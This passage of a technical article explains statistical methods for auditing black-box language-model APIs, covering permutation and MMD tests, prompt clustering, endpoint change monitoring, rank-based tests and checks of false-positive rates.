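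This approach can discard most of the data. One of their designs has 300 blocks of 1,000 requests and a carryover of 5,000 requests, so each section needs six blocks. A section is kept only if all six coin flips agree, which leaves 1.56 of the 50 sections on average. A one-sided test at the 5% level needs at least five sections, and the design leaves fewer than five 98% of the time. An MMD test needs six sections, just as label swaps need six prompts.

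Liu and Zhong also test whether carryover lasts longer than a proposed length m, by checking whether the assignment just before a section predicts the section's outcomes after its first m periods. A rejection shows that m is too short, but the test may fail to reject only because it has low power, so an auditor should choose m from what is known about the provider's caches and sessions.

### Hourly and daily monitoring of live services

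Randomizing the order requires both models to be available at once. An auditor who wants to know whether an endpoint has changed since last month can't query the old version. The auditor can instead measure how much the endpoint usually varies.

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tracked 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months. They sent the one-letter prompt "x" and recorded the log probabilities the service returned for the most likely first tokens. For each endpoint, they averaged each token's log probability over the latest 24 readings and over the 24 before them, then took the average absolute difference across tokens. Hourly testing with this method costs about 14 cents per endpoint a year at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $146 for Gao and colleagues' test.

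They also define a permutation test for this statistic, but they didn't use its p-values to raise alarms. They raised an alarm only when the statistic exceeded 1.0 and was at least 12 standard deviations above its running mean, taken over 100 values for the same endpoint. The absolute limit screens out small shifts. The relative limit is needed because log probabilities fluctuate with server load and routing, much more on some endpoints than others. Two adjacent days are also arms collected at different times, so a permutation test would treat any ordinary difference between days as evidence of a change. The running mean measures how large those ordinary differences are.

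The limit also needs to be high because the study involves so many comparisons. It covers 42.8 endpoint-years, or about 375,000 hours, so even an exact test at the 5% level, run every hour, would have raised nearly 19,000 false alarms. The estimated standard deviation is also rough, because 100 successive values of the statistic use only about six days of readings, enough for three comparisons that share no data. The limit of 12 is a cautious rule of thumb with an unknown false-positive rate.

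The rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, 34 of them in open-weight models. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. The method can't distinguish a new model from new infrastructure. The overall rate was 0.86 changes per endpoint-year, ranging from zero at OpenAI, over 6.9 endpoint-years, to 2.2 at Fireworks. If changes came at the average rate everywhere, the chance of at least one change between two arms would be 58% if an auditor collected them a year apart and 8% if five weeks apart.

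In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days. They used prompts for which two first tokens were almost equally likely, so that a tiny change in the model could change the output. To exclude passing fluctuations, they counted a change only if the outputs stayed close to the reference sample for at least four days and then far from it for at least four more. They found eight such changes. One matched the public changelog of the provider Together AI, which had redirected requests for a Mistral model to an entirely different one. A changelog can confirm that a model was replaced, which outputs alone cannot do.

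An auditor who searches a long record for the date of a change needs a stricter threshold than one who tests a single preset date. In *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, thresholds that gave false-positive rates of 4% to 6% at one preset date gave rates of 30% to 51% when the researchers applied them to the date with the most extreme statistic. The rates returned to 4% to 6% when the researchers instead set the thresholds using the most extreme statistic from each simulated series without a change.

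### One model a year apart

In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) repeated a fairness audit after a year. The audit gave models a startup pitch, varied the founder's name and university, and recorded how much the models chose to invest. Facchini sent byte-identical prompts to the same dated snapshot of GPT-4.1 on September 14, 2025 and September 14, 2026, with 5,400 calls each time, and ran the audit again five weeks later. Each of the 36 founder names formed a cluster of 150 calls.

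The audit measured nine effects on the investment, in standard deviations. Four changed significantly over the year when Facchini analyzed the results by call, but none did when the results were clustered by name. The p-values below are for that change, corrected for testing nine effects.

| Effect | Sept. 2025 | Sept. 2026 | Oct. 2026 | p by call | p by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
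| French name | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 | under 0.001 | 0.131 |
| Chinese university | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.006 | 0.312 |
| British university | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.049 | 0.609 |

A joint test of all nine effects, also clustered by name, did find a change (p = 0.005). So there is good evidence that the overall pattern changed, but not that any particular effect changed for names beyond these 36. The results by call apply only to the names tested, and they assume that calls made on the same day are independent.

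The October run helps separate a lasting change from ordinary variation. It did not differ significantly from the September 2026 run on any effect. For four of the nine effects, the change over the year was at least four times the change over five weeks, but for three others it was less than twice as large. One repeat is not enough to estimate how much two runs of this model normally differ.

Five other models in the audit kept the same identifier over the five weeks, and three of them showed no change that survived correction. GPT-5.6 Sol's preference for elite universities halved, from 0.34 to 0.17, but the change was not significant when tested by name. Claude Fable 5.1's preference rose from 0.71 to 0.88, which was significant when tested by name. In Claude's October run, the first 5 of the 25 repetitions took 48 minutes and the other 20 took 18, so conditions on the service may have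 changed partway through.

Facchini also compared four older models with their successors, and all four pairs differed overall. In three pairs, the older model's data came from 2025 and the successor's from 2026, so the comparison doesn't separate the change of model from other changes over that year. Only the OpenAI pair ran on the same day, and its difference in the preference for elite universities was not significant after correction. The calls followed a fixed order. In a further study, every model received six pitches in the same sequence, which confounds each pitch with the time of day. Facchini recommends that the next study alternate between models and dates, randomize the order of the pitches and record a server fingerprint with every request.

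When the old model is no longer available, the best substitute is to compare runs from several dates before a suspected change with runs from several dates after it. The auditor can then permute whole runs. As with whole prompts, a test at the 5% level needs at least four runs from each period. A rejection would show that the two periods differ by more than runs within a period usually do, but the cause could still be a change in the service rather than in the model.

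## Reducing each prompt to one unit of evidence

Prompt-level permutation moves dependent outputs together. An auditor can instead reduce each prompt to one output, one average or one p-value, which leaves no dependent outputs to shuffle. All three approaches still assume that outputs to different prompts are independent, so seeds or sessions shared across prompts can cause errors here too.

### One output per prompt

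If the auditor draws a new prompt for every output, each cluster has one member, so the design effect is 1 for any value of ρ. This is the independent-draw layout with a large supply of prompts, so naive permutation of the responses is exact under the prompt-population null.

The next table compares two ways to spend 250 outputs per arm when ρ = 0.3 and the arms have separate prompts.

| Prompts × outputs per prompt | Variance of an arm's average features | Equivalent independent outputs |
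|---|---|---|
| 250 × 1 | 0.0040σ² | 250 |
| 25 × 10 | 0.0148σ² | 68 |

The second design has 3.7 times the variance for the same number of calls. If the first detects a change in one feature 80% of the time, a correctly calibrated test on the second detects it about 31% of the time. Collecting more outputs for the same 25 prompts can't reduce the variance to that of the first design, because it never falls below ρσ²/25, or 0.012σ².

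Oyama, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors*, reach the same conclusion for another statistic, which compares the probabilities that two models assign to a fixed set of responses. With T responses in total and M per prompt, its variance is

$$\frac{M\,V_{\text{between}}+V_{\text{within}}}{T}$$

where the two terms are the variances between and within prompts. This is lowest at M = 1. The result assumes that more independent prompts are available and cost nothing beyond the calls themselves.

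An evaluation can run out of new prompts. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) plans how to allocate a limited number of calls on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, where differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance. The plan was to add new questions first, then new wordings once the 170 questions left after a pilot had been used. A strategy that could only add questions stopped improving at that point.

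The gain from using more prompts is smaller when both models answer the same prompts. If the models are identical, the prompt effects cancel, and 250 prompts with one output per model give as precise a comparison as 25 prompts with 10 outputs per model. If the models' prompt effects have a correlation of only 0.5, the 25-prompt design has 2.6 times the variance for conclusions about the prompt population. With shared prompts, the auditor also has to swap the two outputs to each prompt instead of shuffling outputs across prompts.

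An auditor who already has ten outputs for each of 25 prompts is better off using all of them than keeping one per prompt. Keeping one raises the variance from 0.0148σ² to 0.04σ² and makes the result depend on which outputs are kept. Variation within a prompt also can't be estimated from a single output, so estimating ρ requires a pilot with repeated outputs.

A prompt-matching kernel doesn't work with this design, whether or not the arms share their prompts. If every output has its own prompt, the kernel is zero for any two outputs, so U is zero before and after every shuffle, and p = 1. The auditor needs a kernel that compares outputs from different prompts.

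### Averages by prompt

The second approach suits an auditor with several outputs per prompt. In the same-prompt layout, let $D_i=\bar a_i-\bar b_i$ be the difference between the two arms' average features on prompt i. With equal counts and a response-only kernel, V is the squared length of the average of these differences, so averaging by prompt leaves it unchanged. The p-value changes only because the auditor flips the signs of G differences instead of shuffling 2Gm outputs.

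V still overestimates the squared MMD, because each $D_i$ contains noise and V includes its squared length. Dropping the terms that pair a prompt with itself gives

$$\hat U=\frac{1}{G(G-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\langle D_i,D_j\rangle=\frac{G^2V-\sum_i\lVert D_i\rVert^2}{G(G-1)}$$

If the prompts are independent draws from the population, $D_i$ and $D_j$ are independent, and the expected value of their inner product is the squared length of the average difference. $\hat U$ is therefore an unbiased estimate of the squared MMD between the two models' outputs over the prompt population. The ordinary U-statistic is biased when outputs share prompts, but $\hat U$ remains unbiased even if all ten outputs to a prompt are identical.

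In the earlier refusal example, the refusal rates on the four prompts differ by 1/3, 1/3, 2/3 and 1/3. V is 0.347 and $\hat U$ is 0.333. Both give a p-value of 0.125 under label swaps, because swaps don't change the sum of $\lVert D_i\rVert^2$. The unbiased $\hat U$ is therefore useful for reporting how far apart the models are, but using it doesn't change the result of the test.

When failed requests leave some prompts with fewer outputs than others, averaging by prompt still gives each prompt equal weight, while V computed on individual outputs gives more weight to prompts with more outputs. An auditor interested in the population of prompts will usually want equal weights.

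### Differences that cancel across prompts

Averaging over prompts hides differences that point in opposite directions, as with the earlier medical and legal prompts. The inner product of two prompts' expected differences is 0.08 when both are medical or both are legal, and −0.08 when one is medical and the other is legal. These values average to zero, so adding more prompts will not reveal the change.

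One remedy is to compare the averages prompt by prompt. *Statistical inference on black-box generative models in the data kernel perspective space* (2024) uses such averages to map models. Its method converts each response into a vector, then averages the vectors for each prompt and stores each model's averages in separate rows, one per prompt. Opposite shifts in different rows can't cancel. But random variation within a prompt makes even identical models differ in every row, so a test needs enough outputs per prompt to measure that variation.

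With only one output per prompt in each arm, the auditor has to use similar prompts instead of identical ones. *A Kernel-Based Conditional Two-Sample Test Using Nearest Neighbors* (2024) defines a distance that averages, over prompts, the squared MMD between the two models' output distributions. With a characteristic kernel, this distance is zero only if the models agree on almost every prompt. The test estimates the distance by comparing each pair of outputs with the pairs from the most similar prompts. In the medical and legal case, this keeps the products of 0.08 and drops most of the products of −0.08.

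*Sequential Conditional Paired-Sample Testing with Applications to Online Monitoring* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026) uses neighbors in a test that needs no permutation. One use it suggests is comparing a company's new model with its current one on the same inputs before the company switches. For each new prompt, the test finds the most similar earlier prompts and averages the differences between the two models' outputs on them. It then bets imaginary money that the new pair of outputs will differ in the same direction.

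The bettor starts with 1 unit and never stakes everything. If the models have the same output distribution given the prompt and everything that came before, the bets are fair, and the probability that the bettor's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can check after every prompt and stop as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The outputs don't have to be exchangeable over time, and the two outputs in a pair may depend on each other. The test gains power slowly if the prompts are all very different, because even the nearest earlier prompts are then of little help in deciding which way to bet.

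### Separate tests and combined p-values

The third approach tests each prompt on its own. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, describe a test of this kind for whether a change to a prompt, or a change of model, affects the answers:

1. Draw k independent outputs before the change and k after it.
2. Convert the outputs into vectors and compute the similarity of every pair among the first k, and of every pair with one output from each set.
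3. Measure how much these two collections of similarities differ.
4. Shuffle the 2k outputs between the sets, recompute the similarities each time, and compute the p-value with the 1 included in the numerator and denominator.

Step 4 assumes that the 2k raw outputs are exchangeable if the change has no effect. This holds because all 2k are then independent draws from one distribution. The similarities wouldn't be exchangeable, because with k = 20, all 590 of them are computed from only 40 outputs, and one odd output affects dozens at once. The earlier version by Rauba and colleagues, *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models* (2024), assumed exchangeability "in the similarity space". The 2025 version assumes it for the outputs instead, and explains that the assumption fails for similarity scores because they are correlated.

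In one case study, researchers asked models a healthcare question with and without telling them to play a role. GPT-4's answers changed significantly when it played a comedian or a conference reviewer, but not when it played any of the four medical roles. Another study held the prompt fixed and changed the model, as an audit does. Only two of the eight other models differed significantly from GPT-4. In the 2024 version, the average p-value for GPT-2, a far weaker model, was 0.10. The test evidently has little power with only a few outputs per prompt, and those outputs provide no evidence about other prompts.

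Adding prompts would help with both problems, but the auditor can't put all the outputs in one pool. With fixed counts per prompt, the pooled outputs are no longer exchangeable, even though the outputs to each prompt are. One solution is to compute a p-value $p_i$ for each of G prompts and combine them by Fisher's method:

$$X=-2\sum_{i=1}^{G}\ln p_i$$

If the p-values are independent and each prompt's test is valid, comparing X with a chi-squared distribution with 2G degrees of freedom keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. With 25 prompts and a p-value of 0.2 on each, X is 80.5 and the combined p-value is about 0.004. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, which would require a p-value of 0.002 or less on at least one of the 25 prompts but is valid under any dependence between prompts.

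Fisher's method is not valid when the prompts' p-values are dependent. In the extreme case where a shared session gives all 25 prompts the same p-value, Fisher's statistic X crosses the 5% threshold whenever that p-value is below 0.26, so the false-positive rate is 26%.

The method also needs enough outputs per prompt. With two per arm, the smallest p-value an MMD permutation test can give for a prompt is 1/3. Even if all 25 prompts reach that minimum, the combined statistic X is only 54.9, below the threshold of 67.5, so the combined test cannot reject. Summing the per-prompt MMD statistics and shuffling the arm labels within each prompt avoids this problem.

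Testing each prompt separately can find differences that cancel across prompts, because an MMD p-value doesn't show the direction of a difference. For the same reason, separate tests miss small shifts that are in the same direction on every prompt. In the refusal example, the four p-values are 1, 1, 0.4 and 1, and Fisher's method combines them into a p-value of 0.99. Within-prompt permutation with a response-only kernel gives 0.05 on the same answers.

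### The rank-based uniformity test

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, which appeared at ICLR 2026, takes one response per prompt from the audited service and many from a reference model that the auditor runs locally. At each token of a response, the reference model ranks its whole vocabulary by probability, and the response's score is the average logarithm of its tokens' ranks. A response made entirely of top-ranked tokens scores 0, and lower-ranked tokens raise the score.

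For prompt i, let $s_i$ be the score of the service's response and $s_{i1},\dots,s_{iR}$ the scores of R reference responses. The rank is

$$r_i=\frac1R\Bigl(\#\{j:s_{ij}<s_i\}+U_i\,\#\{j:s_{ij}=s_i\}\Bigr)$$

where $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's response scores above 80 of 100 reference responses and ties with five, its rank is somewhere between 0.80 and 0.85.

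If the service runs the reference model, every rank is close to uniform between 0 and 1 for both easy and hard prompts, so a single test can combine the ranks even though the responses aren't exchangeable across prompts. The last step is a Cramér–von Mises test, which sorts the ranks and adds up their squared distances from an evenly spaced sequence.

The rank is not exactly uniform when the number of reference responses, R, is finite. Counting the service's own response among the ties and dividing by R + 1 would make it exactly uniform. With R = 100, the difference is very small.

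The researchers compared their rank test with Gao and colleagues' MMD test, using 100 calls to the service per trial for each. The rank test used 100 prompts once each, with 100 reference responses per prompt. The MMD test used ten prompts with ten outputs each and 500 permutations. A third test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, used the same data and scores as the rank test but pooled the scores from all prompts without ranking them. The table shows each test's power, averaged as the share of responses from a quantized model varied from none to all.

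| Quantized model | Rank test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 | 0.017 |
| Llama, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.474 |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 | 0.330 |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| Llama, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 | 0.005 |
| Mistral, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 | 0.006 |

The rank test did better than the MMD test against 4-bit quantization and in all six jailbreak cases (three hidden prompts on each of two models). In the jailbreak cases, the rank test averaged 0.86 to 0.90 and the MMD test 0.75 to 0.82. But the rank test had ten times as many prompts, a hundred times as many reference responses, and the reference model's token probabilities, so the comparison doesn't show that ranks are better than kernels as such.

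*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* states that the rank test's false-positive rate equals the significance level, α. The closest measurements of this rate come from running the same model on two types of GPU, with 500 trials at the 5% level.

| Same model, different GPU | Rank test | MMD | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 9.4% | 14.2% | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 5.8% | 13.8% | 0.4% |
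| Gemma | 6.0% | 8.4% | 0.0% |

These rates can include detections of real differences, because different hardware can slightly change the outputs. That may explain some of the MMD's excess rejections. Clustering by prompt does not explain them, because a free shuffle rejects too rarely when the arms share prompts.

The KS column shows that effect. Both sets of scores came from the same 100 prompts, but the test treated differences between prompts as noise, so it almost never rejected. For a comparison of averages, a ρ of about 0.6 would give a rejection rate of 0.2%. Ranking within each prompt removed those differences, and average power against 4-bit Gemma rose from 0.017 to 0.392 on the same kind of data.

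Scores based on tokens can also be less sensitive to formatting. One service left out the space at the start of each response, which shifted every character by one position. The character-level MMD test rejected 100% of the time, compared with 19% for the rank test. Restoring the space lowered the MMD test's rate to 21%.

The rank test can also miss a change that raises the scores on half of the prompts and lowers them on the other half, because the pooled ranks can still look uniform. It can't detect a change that leaves the distribution of scores the same on every prompt.

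The method's main limit is that the auditor needs a trusted local copy of the model and its token probabilities. This rules out comparing two closed services, or one closed service on two dates. As *DiFR* notes, the method doesn't need the service's random seeds, and the MMD needs only samples.

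## Checking the false-positive rate by comparing a model with itself

Every correction so far assumes that certain outputs are independent, but a provider's caches, servers and batches can make them dependent without the auditor knowing. The auditor can check the whole procedure by repeatedly running it on two sets of outputs from the same model. Every rejection is then a false positive, so the share of trials that end in rejection estimates the test's real false-positive rate.

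1. Choose one model, ideally on the endpoint that the real study will query.
2. Collect two arms from it exactly as in the real study, with the same numbers of prompts and outputs and the same plan for seeds, sessions, order of calls and time between arms.
3. Run the planned test, with the same kernel, statistic, shuffling scheme and level.
4. Repeat, with new prompts, sessions or days wherever the real study would draw them afresh.
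5. Divide the number of rejections by the number of trials.

An auditor who skips step 4 might use the same 25 prompts for the reference arm and the same other 25 for the test arm in every trial. All the trials then share one chance difference between the two lists. The test might reject in most trials with one pair of lists and in hardly any with another, so the auditor needs many pairs to estimate the average false-positive rate.

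### How many trials are enough

If the true false-positive rate is p, the measured rate over N independent trials has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$.

| Trials | Standard error at a true rate of 5% | 5% plus two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 points | 14.7% |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 9.4% |
| 500 | 1.0 point | 6.9% |
| 2,000 | 0.5 points | 6.0% |

A measured rate of 7% over 100 trials is therefore no evidence of a fault. A calibrated test gives seven or more rejections 23% of the time, and seven rejections are compatible with any true rate from about 3% to 14%. Morris, White and Crowther (2019), in *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, advise researchers to choose the number of repetitions based on the standard error they can accept. The planning template in *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* uses 10,000 repetitions, which keeps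 the standard error at or below half a percentage point even when the rejection rate is 50%.

Comparing a model with itself 100 times, at 250 outputs per arm, takes 50,000 calls, which is too many for most auditors on a live endpoint. Reusing runs helps less than it seems to, because 20 runs of one model form 190 pairs, but at most ten of those pairs can be chosen without using a run twice. Even if the test rejects in none of ten independent trials, its true false-positive rate could be as high as 26%.

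With few trials, dividing each observed V by the average of its shuffled values is more informative than counting rejections. If the shuffling is right, these ratios should average about 1. With 20 trials and ten equal feature directions, their average has a standard error of 0.1, so the ratio of 0.7 calculated earlier for shared prompts would be three standard errors below 1. The number of rejections would not reveal this problem, because even a calibrated test has no rejections in 20 trials 36% of the time.

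### How a random split hides the fault

Repeatedly splitting one large pool of outputs at random into two arms and running the test on each split cannot show whether clustering inflates the false-positive rate. The random split makes the naive permutation test exact, as randomly assigning query slots does, however strongly the outputs depend on each other.

With the earlier yes-or-no model, a test at level 1/3 had a false-positive rate of 1/2 when each arm had two outputs to its own prompt. An auditor might try to check that rate by pooling the four outputs and splitting them at random. Half the time, all four match and the test can't reject. The rest of the time, there are two yeses and two noes, and a random split puts the yeses in one arm and the noes in the other one time in three. The measured rate is therefore 1/6, which is below the test's level of 1/3, so the check misses the fault.

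The same thing happens in larger audits. With ten outputs per prompt, ρ = 0.3 and one feature direction, the calculated false-positive rate of naive permutation was 31% with separate prompts and 1.9% with shared ones. Random splits of single outputs would give about 5% in both cases, so this check would miss both the false alarms with separate prompts and the loss of power with shared ones.

The auditor has to form the arms at the level at which the real arms differ.

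| How the real arms differ | How to form the same-model arms |
|---|---|
| Separate prompts | Assign whole prompts to arms at random |
| Same prompts, separate sessions | Give each arm its own sessions |
| Different days | Collect each arm on its own day |
| Random assignment of single calls | Assign single calls at random |

Randomly assigning whole prompts to arms exposes the error in naive permutation, but it also guarantees that whole-prompt permutation is exact. To check whole-prompt permutation, the auditor needs to collect each arm's outputs in separate sessions and on separate dates, as in the real study.

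*The Date You Didn't Set* (2026) tested the effect of moving only the date in the system prompt forward by one day. Across combinations of model and benchmark, a median of 4.3% of questions switched between right and wrong answers, and as many as 22.9% did in one case. Changing only the batch size had about the same typical effect (4.2%). A pool collected in one afternoon contains none of the variation from dates.

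Biologists face the same problem when comparing gene activity in individual cells. Cells from one replicate, such as one mouse, resemble each other, as outputs to one prompt do. *Confronting false discoveries in single-cell differential expression* (Squair, Gautier and colleagues, 2021) reports simulations in which whole replicates were randomly assigned to a fake treatment or control group, with no real difference between the groups. Methods that treated cells as independent produced hundreds of false differences. Adding cells increased the number of false differences, while adding replicates reduced it. Methods that first combined each replicate's cells avoided the false findings. The researchers also shuffled real cells among replicates, which lowered the variance between replicates for 98.2% of genes in one dataset. A naive shuffle relies on this artificially low variance.

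*Reproducibility of Methods to Detect Differentially Expressed Genes from Single-Cell RNA Sequencing* instead built its null data by sampling single cells at random from the two groups combined. On these data, most methods had false-positive rates close to 5% for highly expressed genes. The two evaluations differ in other ways besides how they split the data, but a random sample of cells could not have exposed a failure to account for replicates.

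Null data can also be too simple in other ways. *LLM GerryMandering* (Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues, 2026) examines audits of whether language models treat a combination of identities differently than each identity alone would predict. A common criterion flags a combination if its answers lie farther from the average than those for either identity alone, and judges significance by shuffling identities across all the fictional people in the audit. The researchers built 150 datasets from models' real answers, keeping the effect of each identity but removing every interaction. The criterion wrongly flagged an average of 66.1 of the 738 combinations per dataset, and at least one in every dataset. It would have looked sound on data with fully shuffled identities, because those data match its null hypothesis.

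Their own method averaged only 0.09 false flags per dataset when the simulated answers were continuous. When they rounded the answers to the questionnaire's scale, as real answers are, it gave at least one false flag in 20% of datasets, against a target of 5%.

### Simulating the null from a reference model

Same-model draws can also set the rejection threshold, as in the null simulation behind the main results of Gao and colleagues. If B simulated pairs of arms give the statistics $T_1,\dots,T_B$ and the real arms give T, the p-value is

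$$p=\frac{\#\{i:T_i\ge T\}}{B}$$

This check does not require exchangeable outputs, so fixing the number of outputs per prompt is harmless if the simulation uses the same numbers. But the real arms must vary as much as the simulated ones, and whether they do depends on how the auditor collects the outputs.

Suppose the simulation uses independent local draws, but the 250 outputs in the test arm are collected from an endpoint in ten sessions of 25 outputs each, and sessions account for 10% of the variance. The design effect is then 3.4 in the test arm and 1 in the reference arm. The observed V averages (3.4 + 1)/2 = 2.2 times the simulated V, and the false-positive rate with one feature direction is about 19%. Naive permutation would lead to the same error.

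An auditor can build some of this noise into the simulation. In their log-probability study, Chauvin and colleagues mixed their 16 test prompts with 48 random prompts from real conversations so that local models would behave like models on a busy server. They ran 1,000 same-model tests for each model. They left out this background traffic when they tested the MMD, reasoning that random token sampling matters far more than batch noise at temperature 1.

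For a closed model, the auditor can query the same endpoint again. *KBF* (2026), a method that identifies models by their answers to a set of probe questions, sends the same questions to the reference endpoint a second time and counts the answers that don't match the stored ones. It then uses an upper confidence bound on the mismatch rate as the expected error rate for an unchanged model. The bound treats each question as an independent trial, so it would be too low if a change in server load could alter many answers at once. The method's evaluation therefore adds separate comparisons of the reference with itself.

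*CADet* (Guille-Escuret, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2022) proposed "clean calibration", a variant of the MMD test that combines simulation and permutation to detect unusual images. It draws two sets of samples from the reference distribution and one from the distribution under test, all the same size. The observed statistic compares the test set with one reference set, while the null distribution comes from pooling the two reference sets and splitting them at random. The test set therefore can't distort the null distribution, but the method needs twice as many reference samples.

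The benefit of clean calibration depended on the task. With three images per set, it raised the score for detecting adversarially altered images from 35.2 to 70.5, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. In a comparison of two versions of a standard image collection, with 200 images per set, its power was 68.6%, slightly below the ordinary test's 70.2%.

Clean calibration is also inexact, even for independent data, because the splits never include the test set. At the 5% level, it rejects a true null nearly a quarter of the time when each set has two observations, the single feature is normally distributed and the statistic is V. The error shrinks as the sets grow. Splitting the reference sets by individual outputs would also break up any clusters in them, as naive permutation does.

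### False-positive rates in *Model Equality Testing*

Gao and colleagues compared full-precision models with themselves, usually with 100 trials for each of ten prompt lists. At a nominal level of 5%, they found these average rates:

| Kernel and data | False-positive rate |
|---|---|
| Hamming, tokens, eight models | 4–7% |
| Hamming, characters, five models | 5–7% |
| Hamming, tokens, other sets of prompts | 4–6% |
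| Edit distance, tokens, three models | 4–7% |
| Identical completions only, Wikipedia prompts | 1–2% |

The false-positive rate in the last row is low, probably because exact matches are so rare that ties make the test conservative. On coding prompts, where matches are common, the same kernel's rate was 5%.

The Hamming rates are close to those of a calibrated test. They average 5.6% over the eight models, an excess too small to matter in practice. Part of the scatter comes from the thresholds, because all 100 trials for a prompt list use the same 1,000 simulated values. That alone gives each list's true rate a standard error of about 0.7 points.

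Dependence that arises during collection wouldn't affect these rates, because the researchers resampled both the arms and the simulated null distribution from the same stored completions. If a fault had filled the store with copies of just 50 different answers to each prompt, every arm would still have consisted of independent draws from that store, and the measured rate would still have been about 5%. Morris and colleagues list this among the pitfalls of simulation studies, since resampling a dataset gives results for an infinite population with exactly that dataset's characteristics. The low rates confirm that the code and the thresholds work for independent draws, but they don't show that 250 fresh calls to an endpoint behave like independent draws.

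### The 10% rate in the endpoint audit

For their audit of commercial endpoints, Gao and colleagues used a stricter level of 1% and a rule with two conditions. An endpoint's sample had to differ significantly from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of the model. If the endpoint runs the 32-bit version, the false-positive rate is

$$P(p_{32}<0.01\ \text{and}\ p_{16}<0.01)\le P(p_{32}<0.01)\le 0.01$$

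Yet the rule rejected 10% of the time when the researchers compared the 32-bit Llama-3.1 8B with itself on the coding benchmark HumanEval. Of the other 15 false-positive rates in the audit, 13 were between 0% and 2%, and two were 4%, both for the same model on chat prompts. After a correction for combining three sets of prompts, the 32-bit model's rate was still 6%.

Chance probably doesn't explain this figure. In 100 trials, the researchers' usual number, a test with a true rate of 1% would have less than a one in ten million chance of giving ten or more rejections. One rejection would be unremarkable if there were only ten trials, but the neighboring entries of 1%, 2% and 4% can't come from ten trials. The figure could still depend on only a few independent samples if the trials reused them. Error in the threshold is too small to explain the figure, since 1,000 simulated values give a standard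 error of about 0.3 percentage points at the 1% level.

The same model's scores on this benchmark are also odd. Its 32-bit version solved 67% of the coding problems and its 16-bit version only 39%, although both versions of Llama-3 8B solved 17%. A gap that large suggests that the stored completions differ in something besides precision. Such a difference would explain why the second condition gave no extra protection, because the 32-bit samples would easily differ from the 16-bit ones. But the first condition alone should have kept the false-positive rate at 1%. Gao and colleagues discuss the rule's loss of power but not the 10% figure.

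This problem affects the audit's verdicts less than it affects single tests. The audit failed an endpoint only if at least half of its tests rejected. If ten independent tests each had a 10% false-positive rate, five or more would falsely reject about 0.2% of the time.

### False alarms in drift detectors

Companies also use the MMD to monitor the data entering their machine-learning systems. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (Singh, 2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with five detectors, using a census table of about 30,000 people. In the trials without drift, each day's batch was a random sample from the same table. The observations were therefore independent, so the study doesn't test what happens when a day's observations resemble each other.

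At the 5% level, a calibrated test should raise an average of 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. The MMD test, with 100 permutations, averaged between 0 and 0.4, depending on the batch size. Over all ten batch sizes and five repetitions, it raised nine false alarms in 1,500 days, or 0.6%, compared with the expected 75.

The "standard" rows in the tables may mistakenly repeat the results corrected for multiple comparisons. Singh writes that the correction, a stricter threshold of about 0.007, greatly reduced false alarms, but the tables list identical numbers with and without it. With 100 permutations, the stricter threshold should give a false-alarm rate of about 1%, which fits the reported alarms much better than the 5% expected without the correction.

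The MMD test also almost never detected the drift that Singh created by raising people's ages by 5 to 20 years. A test that never rejects passes every same-model comparison, so an auditor should also run trials with a known difference, such as a quantized copy of the model or a small share of outputs from another one. Rahul and colleagues added interactions of known size to their null datasets. Their method detected 84% of these interactions, while the common criterion detected 32%, even after they corrected its null distribution.
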